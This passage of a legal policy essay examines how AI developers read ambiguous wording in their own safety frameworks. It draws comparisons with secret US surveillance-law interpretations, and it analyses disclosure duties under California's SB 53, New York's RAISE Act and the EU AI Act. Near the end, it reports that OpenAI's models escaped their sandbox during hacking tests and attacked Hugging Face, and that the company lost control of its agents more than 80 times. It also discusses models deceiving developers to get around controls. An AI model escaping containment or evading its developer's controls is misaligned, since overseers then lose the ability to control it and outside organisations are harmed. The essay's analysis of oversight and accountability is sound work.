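The work of the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gives this objection some support. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he set out eight requirements for law, including that rules be public, clear and fairly stable, and that officials act in line with the rules they have announced. A secret reading that contradicts a public statute fails this last requirement, which Fuller called congruence. But he did not extend it to what he called managerial direction. As Luban (2000) explains in *Natural Law as Professional Ethics*, a manager can depart from his own general instructions whenever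 circumstances require. A shop manager who has told her staff to close at six can stay open for a late customer without wronging anyone. A safety framework could be a similar instruction from a company's leaders to its engineers.

Managerial direction may describe the framework's role inside the company, but the company also publishes it. Managerial direction suits subordinates who share the manager's aims, and a hospital worried about hackers is not OpenAI's subordinate. Luban adds that Fuller thought private parties could make law too, and that he considered the terms of a contract to be law just as much as the state's rules about contracts. So being a private party doesn't by itself excuse a company from congruence, Fuller's requirement that rules be applied as announced.

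A safety framework is not a contract, because nobody outside the company agreed to it. Congruence, the requirement that officials apply the law as published, applies less well to AI developers than the reason behind it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), when officials routinely apply different norms from the published ones, people find it hard to form expectations and plan ahead. A hospital deciding how much to spend on its defences could be misled in the same way if a developer privately read its promise differently from the published wording.

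Self-authorship also has a drawback that statutes lack. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) discusses the idea that vague rules give power to whoever applies them. A parent who tells a child to go out and have fun leaves nearly every decision to the child, but can keep most of them by setting a time and a boundary. Congress gives up power to officials when it writes a vague statute, but a developer that writes a vague commitment keeps that power because it applies the rule itself. The vagueness also makes it harder for outsiders to show that the developer was wrong.

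Legislators are also turning these promises into duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists safety frameworks among the measures that recur in US state bills and international rules. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require more detailed frameworks than California's SB 53, according to METR. The first objection is therefore only partly right. Unlike officials who stretch a statute, a developer that stretches its own commitments does not override elected representatives, but those commitments affect other people and increasingly have legal force.

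### Can a developer misread its own words?

Someone who accepts this might still think that whoever made a promise knows best what it means. Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, draws a useful comparison with games that have an official scorer. The scorer's rulings are final, but they can still be wrong, because the scoring rule has a core of settled meaning. Mistakes would be impossible only if the rule were that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, which Hart called a different game, "scorer's discretion".

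A developer judges whether it has kept its own commitments, and its judgments are final unless a court or regulator steps in, but they can still be wrong. For example, OpenAI would misread "sufficiently minimize" if it released a High model with no safeguards, whatever its leaders had meant by the phrase.

Hart's theory applies well to AI safety frameworks because it is mainly about language. But most disputes are about cases that a rule doesn't clearly cover, where his theory helps less. Hart wrote that the interpreter then has to decide whether the new case resembles the plain ones "sufficiently" in "relevant" respects. The word "sufficiently" is also disputed in OpenAI's framework, and "relevant" in Section 215. Hart thought such a decision was in effect a choice, even when the interpreter had good reasons for it.

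English courts interpret a contract by asking what a reasonable person who knew the background would take its words to mean, not what one side privately intended. By that test, OpenAI's appeal to its "intended meaning" in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would count for little unless readers could have inferred that meaning from the text and its context.

If a clause remains ambiguous, a court may read it against the party that drafted it, because that party could have written it more clearly. English courts often used this maxim, called *contra proferentem*, against harsh clauses in which a business excluded its own liability. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, it would favour one of the two readings that required OpenAI to do more.

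The maxim does not apply perfectly to a framework, which has no second party whose reading could prevail, because it was made to settle disputes between the parties to an agreement. It could also encourage developers to promise less, since it does not affect a weak promise that is clearly worded.

Criminal courts read an ambiguous statute in favour of the accused. With an ordinary statute, this agrees with the rule that ambiguity counts against the author, because the state wrote the words. The two rules would conflict if a developer faced a penalty under its own framework, since it would be both the author and the accused. Even if the penalty were not criminal, the developer could argue that it deserved fair warning. That argument is fairly weak because the developer chose the words, although OpenAI chose the disputed ones in April 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

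The government's lawyers had not written the word "relevant", so nobody could have invoked against them the maxim that ambiguous wording is read against its drafter. A developer writes its own rules, so its position on this point is weaker than the lawyers' was.

### Why reinterpret a text you can rewrite?

People are tempted to stretch the meaning of a text when they can't easily change its wording. In 1992 Congress required makers of digital recording equipment to pay royalties, but its definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. MP3 players made the law obsolete within six years. *The governance misspecification problem* recounts that the music industry asked an appeals court to interpret the definition creatively. The judges refused, though they admitted that their decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

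A developer in that position could publish a new definition, so it is unclear what the company would gain from privately reinterpreting the old one. The documented cases include at least as many open amendments as private reinterpretations.

A company that stretches the meaning of a valued word may keep the reputation that goes with it. If the company openly amends its promise instead, a journalist can print the old and new versions side by side. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies use safety practices partly to look responsible and to keep control of regulation. They cite the term "open source", which has no settled definition but can bring lighter treatment under the EU's AI Act. Meta called its Llama models open source, and several news outlets repeated the description, though critics disputed it.

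It is unclear how much a company suffers for openly amending a commitment. Yew and Judge describe incentives but do not measure them, and when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, an unhappy critic still credited it with some integrity.

Legal exposure is probably a stronger motive. An amendment applies only from the day it takes effect, but a reading can also cover past conduct, because the company claims the words always had that meaning. OpenAI's engineers had already used GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards by the time the company announced its reading of the misalignment requirement, and an amendment could not have made that use compliant.

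Speed matters less, although a team that finds a problem the day before a launch may not want to wait for a board to approve an amendment.

The objection does give a reason to expect fewer private readings of safety commitments than of surveillance law. Such readings should be most common where a company has already acted or is about to release a model. GPT-5.3-Codex fits this pattern, but Astra fits less well. OpenAI had several weeks before Astra's release to reword the instruction to halt but left it unchanged, so being able to amend a text easily is evidently not enough to make a company do it.

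### Collecting records and omitting safeguards

The secret reading of "relevant" let the government take the records of people who could not refuse. A company that reads a safety promise loosely omits a protection, perhaps one that no law required. Legal theorists often treat these situations differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a presumption that ordinary people may do whatever the law does not forbid, and suggests the opposite presumption for officials, who would need express authority. On this view, the government should not use a doubtful power, while a company that reads its promise narrowly is only taking back some freedom it gave up.

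Narrow readings of a law can also protect people from the state, whereas a narrow reading of a safety promise leaves them less protected. *The governance misspecification problem* gives the example of a US law against using a computer "without authorization". Read literally, the law made it a crime to share a password with a partner or look at social media at work. Prosecutors charged several people for breaking websites' terms or their employers' rules before the courts settled on narrower readings.

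The best reply is that the people a dangerous model puts at risk cannot refuse either. A patient whose hospital loses its records to an AI-assisted attack had no say in what "sufficiently" meant. The presumption of freedom is also less persuasive when one company's choice could harm thousands of strangers than when a person decides how to run their own life.

Even so, this objection remains stronger than the others. The government took people's records as soon as the collection began, while a missing safeguard may never cause harm, or could cause harm much greater than a loss of privacy. The history of Section 215 is therefore very weak evidence of how much damage a loose reading of a framework would do. It is better evidence of how interpreters behave when a generous reading gives them what they want and other people bear the consequences.

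### What can outsiders learn from a system card?

The government classified its readings, but AI developers have published some of theirs, as OpenAI did in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. When a company does not state its reading, outsiders can try to infer it from the test scores, the rating and the decision to release.

It is hard to infer a rule from an example. Hart describes a father who takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy can't tell whether he must use the same hand, move at the same speed or keep the hat off once he is inside. A system card that gives a rating without the rule behind it leaves readers with the same problem. They know that GPT-5.3-Codex was rated High, but not which of its scores determined the rating. Comparing several cards would narrow the possibilities if the tests did not keep changing.

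Companies may also leave information out. Lawfare criticised draft AI bills that would have let developers redact whatever they considered necessary to protect trade secrets, with no process for checking the redactions. A card published on release day also comes too late for anyone who wants to contest a reading about internal use.

The objection shows that developers are not as secretive as the FISC was. It is still consistent with the more modest claim that outsiders learn of most release decisions but only some of the readings of safety commitments behind them.

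### Caution as a counterexample

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High and Astra as Critical when it had respectable arguments for lower ratings, which suggests that elastic words do not only help interpreters get what they want. These decisions look like good interpretation on Fuller's theory. Fuller (1958) argued in *Positivism and fidelity to law* that interpreters look for the objectives of whole provisions, not the meanings of single words. In reply to Hart, he imagined a group that wanted to mount a military truck as a war memorial in a park where vehicles were banned. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule should keep it out. According to Schauer (2008), Fuller meant that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without understanding its purpose.

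A capability threshold is meant to bring in protections before anyone gets hurt, so a company that is unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold serves that purpose by assuming it has. The EU's code of practice for AI developers, as quoted in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, calls interpretation by purpose "particularly important" because AI is developing so fast.

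However, a rule's purpose does little to restrain an interpreter who can choose that purpose. The US government defended its broad reading of "relevant" partly by arguing that Congress wanted to help investigators prevent attacks. The EU code leaves less room for this because it specifies that the purpose is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

OpenAI's two cautious ratings also look less burdensome given its next decisions. It took a strict view of whether GPT-5.3-Codex was High, then a lenient view of what that rating required inside the company. It also took a strict view of whether Astra was Critical, then a lenient view of what "halt" meant. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, and the safeguards for Astra were expensive. The cases do rule out the simple claim that developers always read vague terms in their own favour. But a company can more easily accept a severe rating if it also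 decides what the rating requires.

A company can also stop being cautious. Hart discusses laws that require "safe systems" of work. Legislators may have an agency specify what that phrase means for an industry, sometimes after hearing arguments on both sides, so that firms do not have to interpret the vague standard themselves and risk a penalty later. Nobody has set a comparable rule for OpenAI's practice of treating models as High when in doubt, which the Preparedness Framework does not require.

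Fuller thought that habits like this could create obligations for a government. He wrote in *The Morality of Law* that a government must respect "the justified expectations" it creates by how it treats situations its announced rules do not cover (quoted in DBx 2021, on the blog Cafe Hayek). The same argument applies reasonably well to a developer whose past decisions are public. If OpenAI started giving doubtful models the lower rating without announcing it, outsiders would have good grounds to call this a private reinterpretation, even though the text never promised otherwise.

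## What do current laws let regulators learn about a developer's reading?

SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a California court could rule on what "halt" or "sufficiently" means in one of them. The state would first have to find out how the developer read the word. California, New York and the European Union all require developers to disclose a good deal about their frameworks and models. None of them plainly requires a developer to explain how it interprets its own words, although the EU comes fairly close.

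### What SB 53 requires

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the statute's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and manages the risks of using its models internally.

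The law leaves the answers to the company. A developer could comply by describing a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, and then sticking to it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project complained to Nolan about "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". What a developer must do under the law therefore depends almost entirely on how its own framework is worded.

A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It can apparently apply the new text before publishing it, so even an amendment may stay private for a month.

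When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. It must also summarise the "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of its framework. It can publish all of this in a system card. The developer may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

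The rules for internal use are different. The company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public, but legislators changed this before passing it, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

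SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages that risk, and whether a large developer is following its framework. Breaching any of these duties can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The total could be larger if a court counted several violations, but the statute does not define a single violation, so ignoring a framework for 100 days might count as one violation or 100.

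### Does a company have to disclose how it reads an ambiguous clause?

No provision of SB 53 directly requires a developer to disclose how it reads its safety framework. The report that accompanies a new model comes closest, because a developer must decide what its framework requires before it can list the steps it took to meet it. But if it decides that a safeguard requirement doesn't apply, it has no step to list. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the contested reading was a reason for leaving something out, so OpenAI might have complied with this part of the law without mentioning that reading.

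The duty to publish modifications doesn't obviously help either. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and a manager who decides in a meeting that a word has a narrower meaning has not changed any document. The attorney general would have a better argument if the company had written its reading into internal guidance that staff followed. That guidance could count as a documented protocol that the company would have to publish, which gives a cautious company a reason not to write its readings down.

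The ban on misleading statements is probably the strongest pressure on a developer to disclose its reading. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer that promised outside tests before any "release", sells an untested model to 4,000 businesses and announces that it has followed its framework. If it privately takes "release" to mean an offer to the general public, the announcement is true under Larkfield's reading but misleading to nearly everyone else. Larkfield could avoid the problem by stating its reading alongside the claim, or by making no claim about compliance.

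A reading about internal use might appear in the confidential summaries, but the Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, does not enforce the law. SB 53 expressly lets the office pass incident reports to other state agencies, but that clause does not mention the internal-use summaries. The attorney general may therefore have to ask the company for them, and first needs a reason to ask.

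Employees could tell regulators how a developer reads its commitments. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated the law and report it to the attorney general. A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group who thought the company had stretched the meaning of a word could use this route. The NSA's lawyers had no comparable outside authority to approach about John Yoo's opinion. The protection does not cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill, or engineers who only overhear discussion of the reading.

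### Is a sincere but strained reading a defence?

SB 53 has an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement has to meet both conditions, so even if Larkfield's managers honestly believed that selling to 4,000 businesses was not a release, they would still have to show that a reasonable company could have thought so.

The exception also covers only statements, not the separate duty to follow the framework. A court could therefore excuse Larkfield for announcing that it had complied and still penalise it for selling the model. Good faith might reduce the penalty, since the amount depends on how severe the violation was.

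OpenAI could probably defend its public statement of confidence as reasonable, because a careful critic had noticed the ambiguity about misalignment safeguards ten months before the company relied on it. But that defense would not settle whether OpenAI had kept the commitment. A court would have to choose between the readings, and SB 53 contains no rule for doing so. Courts must construe the statute liberally, in line with its purposes, but that requirement does not cover documents that companies write.

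A company's reading of a term doesn't matter where SB 53 defines that term. To "deploy" a model, for example, means to make it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Larkfield's sale would clearly be a deployment under the statute, so the company would have to publish its risk summaries whatever it thought "release" meant. It could still argue about what its own promise of outside tests meant.

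### Which document is legally binding?

In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding under California law. The commitments in dispute were in the Preparedness Framework, but since May the company's designated framework has been the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI did not state there which text had been its legal framework from January to May.

The company's designation makes the Frontier Governance Framework the obvious text to enforce, but it is narrower than the Preparedness Framework in some respects. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and only "in some cases" those it uses internally. It also depends on legal thresholds for computing power, which the Preparedness Framework does not use.

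The attorney general would still have two ways to rely on the older document. First, SB 53 defines a framework by what it does, and the Preparedness Framework plainly contains protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Second, OpenAI has written that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the newer one relies on the older one for deployment decisions. A court might conclude that OpenAI cannot exempt some of its protocols from the law by publishing them in a separate document. OpenAI would reply that SB 53 requires one framework, that companies may promise more than the law demands, and that they will stop doing so if every extra promise can lead to a penalty. That is a good policy argument, and the text of SB 53 does not clearly rule out either position.

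The other route, the ban on misleading statements, is more secure because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document it is discussing. If OpenAI falsely told the public that it had followed its Preparedness Framework, that statement could be unlawful even if the framework were entirely voluntary.

Anthropic has divided its promises similarly. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and wrote that its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Both companies therefore offer the regulator a different document from the one outsiders have studied most closely.

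### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble SB 53. The version they first passed would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is at least as open to interpretation as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", but legislators would have chosen the word and judges would have decided what it meant. The amended Act drops this rule and, like SB 53, requires companies to publish frameworks and follow them.

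New York's RAISE Act requires more detailed frameworks than California's law does. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, and sets penalties of up to $3 million for each repeat violation. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and the attorney general brings the lawsuits. More detail should leave less room for surprising readings, and a specialised office might notice them sooner than California's emergency services agency would. But the Act doesn't separately require developers to disclose their interpretations.

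### What the European Union receives

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, those that could cause large-scale damage across the EU. The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

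Signatories deal mainly with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must give it an unredacted copy of their safety framework and, when they put a model on the market, a Model Report. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margins it used, and how it decided to go ahead. OpenAI says it also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification "may no longer hold".

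A justification of this kind is close to a written interpretation, because a company can hardly explain why a risk is acceptable without revealing what it takes "acceptable" to mean. The regulator that receives the justification can also ask further questions. SB 53 requires only summaries of assessments, so EU officials should learn considerably more about OpenAI's reasoning than California officials do.

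The European public sees much less, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An outsider who thinks OpenAI has departed from its public summary, the Frontier Governance Framework, cannot check whether the full text contains a qualification that would excuse the departure.

Under the Code, signatories should interpret its commitments by their purpose. This rule applies to the Code's own words, so it does not directly govern a phrase in OpenAI's framework. But signatories also commit to carrying out the measures in their frameworks. If a company read a measure so narrowly that it no longer reduced any risk, the AI Office could object that the company was not carrying it out. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the purpose rule would favour the readings that required OpenAI to justify the model's safety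 before its staff used it widely. The rule would not help much in deciding how strong the safeguards had to be, since every safeguard reduces risk to some extent.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3 per cent would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum fine for a single violation.

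### Does the research exemption cover internal tests?

These powers may not cover the period when developers do much of their interpreting. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue this exempts the tests behind the July attack on Hugging Face.

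There is a fairly strong case that an exemption for work done before a model reaches the market covers the unreleased research model. OpenAI was measuring the model's hacking ability on its own computers, which is testing in the ordinary sense of the word. The case is much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had already released it and such an exemption should not cover a model that people can already buy.

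The Act also makes an exception for tests in real-world conditions, but this is of limited help to the Commission. The Act treats real-world testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, in which the developer gathers data on how a system performs its intended task. OpenAI did not plan for its models to leave the laboratory and reach Hugging Face's servers.

If the exemption covers most internal tests, it also limits what the Commission can learn about how a company reads words like "halt", which apply while a model is still in development. The AI Office would see the company's account once the model went on sale, after the company had finished the work that the commitment was supposed to stop.

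Even so, by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. An investigation would probably force the Commission to take a position on the exemption, and a court could then review that position.

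### A federal framework that outsiders cannot read

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models for testing up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October analysis in *Lawfare* called the result a licensing system in practice.

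In early November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. That makes the framework closer to secret law than anything the developers have done, because someone who suspects the government of applying its testing rules unfairly may not be able to find them. OpenAI's critics could quote the sentence they thought the company had misread. The government may learn a lot about a developer's reasoning before a launch, but the public can't tell whether officials ask about it.

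In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball mentions another federal effort, a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had set out and companies were beginning to adopt in the autumn.

### Enforcement so far

The July attack exposed a gap in SB 53. The law requires companies to tell the state about "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, partly because the law excludes the kind of evaluation the company was running.

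That account of the exclusion may be too generous to OpenAI. One type of incident under SB 53 requires no injury, only that a model deceive its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law excludes such deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, and nobody had asked the models to deceive OpenAI. The attack might still fall outside the definition if the models escaped without deceiving anyone, or if the risk did not rise enough. But the developer first decides whether an incident counts, so SB 53 also has terms that an interested party can read broadly or narrowly.

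Officials outside California responded without a special AI law. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They thought the company might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, and told it to preserve its records of the attack, its safety procedures for evaluations, and any staff complaints or recommendations about stronger safeguards. These records could show how people inside OpenAI had understood its commitments and whether anyone had argued for a stricter reading, but the letter did not require OpenAI to hand them over.

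The fifteen officials also asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that the tests were safe to run. OpenAI would have had trouble following both this request and its own framework, because it uses such tests to decide whether a model is High or Critical.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, then asked for a stricter law. On 21 August it proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also proposed stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the costs could create a "moat" against smaller rivals, but that the protections might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for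 more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who was amused by OpenAI's account of its past support but welcomed the specific request. The proposals would have extended the law to the development stage, where the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra arose, but would not have required a company to explain how it read its framework at that stage. The legislature had only days left in its session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

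California passed two laws on AI audits in September. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that one sets criteria for independent verification organisations and the other bars unregistered auditors starting in 2029. Both define an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor who checked compliance with SB 53 would have to decide what the company's framework meant, or accept the company's reading. Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom also ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop AI safety regulations.

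The state's investigation of OpenAI became a lawsuit on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the unfair competition law and public nuisance law in its heading, but not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The first allegation is similar to one that SB 53 would allow, but the unfair competition law is much older and does not depend on which document a company designates as its framework.

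The complaint also describes how much the state had learned. OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the attorney general alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has ruled on the state's claims. If they are accurate, a regulator with the power to demand documents had still seen little of the company's internal reasoning four months after the attack. The lawsuit gives the state another way to demand those documents.

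Advocacy groups are trying a similar route. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November with Public Citizen and two other groups, seeks a California court injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private groups cannot collect penalties under SB 53, so the older Unfair Competition Law gives them a way to sue. They would have to meet its conditions for private plaintiffs before they could use the case to obtain a company's documents.

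### Who can see what

The table separates a framework's text from its application to a particular model and from the company's interpretation of the wording.

| Regime | Text | Application to a model | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public | Public summaries at release; confidential summaries on internal use for the emergency office | No direct duty to disclose; attorney general may learn of it from staff or by subpoena |
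| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Public, in more detail | Public summaries at release; incident reports for the state | No direct duty to disclose |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Full text for the AI Office; summary for the public | Full Model Report for the AI Office; summary for the public where necessary | Largely visible to the AI Office through the company's justification; mostly hidden from the public |
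| US federal testing framework | Executive order is public; government withholds details of the framework | Government and the developer | Government at most |
| State consumer-protection and nuisance law | Whatever the company has published | Investigators, through subpoenas | Investigators and opposing parties, if they obtain internal documents; the public, if the documents become evidence in open court |

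## Did publishing surveillance interpretations end secret readings?

No AI law plainly requires a developer to publish how it reads its own framework. Congress imposed a duty of that kind on the US government in 2015, when the USA FREEDOM Act ended the bulk collection of telephone records and required the government to publish the FISC's important interpretations of the law. The government has since released many opinions that it would once have kept secret. But in late November 2026 it was still withholding the opinion that authorises one of its main surveillance programmes.

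### What the government has to publish

Under the U.S. Code, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, must consult the attorney general and review every opinion of the FISC, or of the court that hears its appeals, that contains a "significant construction or interpretation" of any law. The director must then publish the opinion "to the greatest extent practicable". The one example Congress gave is a new reading of "specific selection term", the phrase it used in 2015 to stop the government from asking for everyone's records at once. Congress presumably did not want that phrase's meaning to expand in secret, as the meaning of "relevant" had.

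The director may black out parts of an opinion. If national security requires it, the director may also withhold the whole opinion, but must then publish the attorney general's summary of the interpretation. The summary must state that it is not part of the court's opinion. The exception is sensible because an agency can often keep a technique secret while telling the public what the court thinks the law means. Its weakness is that the attorney general, who writes the summary, runs the department that argued the government's side.

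The 2015 Act set no deadline. In April 2024 Congress gave the director 180 days from the start of each review, but the provision sets no penalty for being late. The duty is also still loosely worded, and the executive branch decides which opinions are "significant" and how much it is "practicable" to release.

### What came out, and when

Officials had earlier suggested that publication was nearly impossible. They began trying to declassify the court's rulings in 2010 but had released none by January 2013. A senior intelligence official said that removing the secret parts left nothing both intelligible and important, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Surveillance Court Orders Prove Hard to Declassify* (2013).

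Snowden's leaks came five months later. Over the next nine years, the government released dozens of opinions and orders totaling thousands of pages, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2022). Many dated from the period when officials had found the task so hard, so their reluctance to release more was at least part of the obstacle.

The 2015 Act was only partly responsible for the releases. They began before Congress passed it, and ODNI treated the duty to publish as covering new opinions. It released older ones by choice or in response to freedom of information requests. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the ACLU asked the FISC in 2016 to unseal its significant opinions from 2001 to 2015, arguing that the First Amendment required this. The FISC decided that it had no jurisdiction, and in November 2021 the Supreme Court declined to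 take the case.

By January 2018 ODNI had released all but seven of the significant older rulings on its list, and it released the remaining seven in August 2022. In one of the seven, the FISC had ordered the Justice Department to clarify which part of the definition of "electronic surveillance" it thought applied to a classified technique. Another had stayed secret because of an administrative error, which nobody outside the government could have spotted because they did not know the document existed.

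New opinions have also come out late. Section 702 of FISA, which Congress passed in 2008, let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The FISC instead approved the government's procedures for up to a year at a time. It gave one such approval on 21 April 2022. The government published the opinion 13 months later, after the year of surveillance it authorized had ended, with what ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* (2023) calls "significant redactions".

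### A company wins an argument about a definition

Once the FISC had approved the procedures, the government could direct an "electronic communication service provider" to help. The definition covered telephone companies, email services, and firms that store or process other people's data. It also included a catch-all for "any other communication service provider" with access to messages in transit or in storage.

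In 2022 a company asked the FISC to exempt one of its services from a directive. It accepted that it was a provider when it offered certain other services. The government argued that the disputed service also fitted the definition, either as an electronic communication service or, failing that, under the residual category.

In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Petition to Set Aside or Modify Directive* (2022), the judge rejected both arguments. He looked at the service rather than the whole company, because a firm that runs an email system does not necessarily act as a communication provider in everything else it sells. To qualify, a service must give its users the ability to send or receive messages. Earlier courts had held that a mobile phone does not qualify, because it only lets its owner use a network that provides that ability. The judge thought the company's service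 was also too far removed from the actual communication. The appeals court agreed in 2023, and the government published both opinions that August, according to ODNI's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order* (2023).

This case went very differently from the one about telephone records. The company had a reason to object and capable lawyers to do it, so the judge saw no need to appoint an independent lawyer to argue against the government. The company also supported its argument with a passage from the FISC's April 2022 opinion, which was still secret. It could do so because the government had given it a redacted copy and supplied more of the text when asked.

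Outsiders learned much less from the published version. The government blacked out the company's name, the kind of service and most of the facts. The published opinion states a rule but hides the example, which is the opposite of the problem with many system cards. A business that rents out servers could read all 21 pages without learning whether the court was discussing a business like its own.

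### A wide definition and a narrow promise

In April 2024, Congress renewed Section 702 and widened the definition in the same Act that set the 180-day deadline. The residual category now included "any other service provider" with access to "equipment that is being or may be used" to carry or store communications, as quoted in Reason's *Revised Section 702 Surveillance Authority Poses More Danger Than Ever*. A firm no longer had to provide a communication service or have access to the messages themselves to fall into the category.

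The chair of the House Intelligence Committee called the change technical. Senator Ron Wyden, who had warned about Section 215 in 2011, told the Senate that it could reach any company that installs or repairs wifi in an American business, home or church. He thought the exceptions would achieve very little, because even if the government could not compel a coffee shop, it could compel the shop's landlord (*Wyden Urges Senate to Reject Expansion of FISA 702 Surveillance*, 2024). Marc Zwillinger, one of the independent lawyers who advise the FISC, also warned that the text covered everyday businesses, according to the Brennan Center's *RISAA's Surveillance Expansion*.

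The government replied that it wanted something much narrower. In a letter of 18 April 2024, the Justice Department committed to using the new definition only for the type of provider in the FISC case. It also said that Section 702 still barred it from targeting anyone inside the United States. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, later set out the committee's intent in the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), where he described the number of companies as "extremely small". The department would give Congress a classified list of them and report every six months on how it used the definition.

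The *New York Times* had reported that the provider was a data centre, but the government did not confirm this. The silence was understandable, because foreign targets could avoid a service once they knew the government was interested in it. But it left the public with a very broad law and a promise they could not check.

Wyden answered that "secret promises are not law", and that this one did not bind even the administration that had made it. He was right that the promise was not legally binding. Warner's statement also had little legal force, because Warner submitted it on 2 May, 12 days after the bill became law. Wyden was less persuasive when he said the promise was worth "exactly nothing", because the classified list and the regular reports would at least let members of Congress notice if the government went beyond it.

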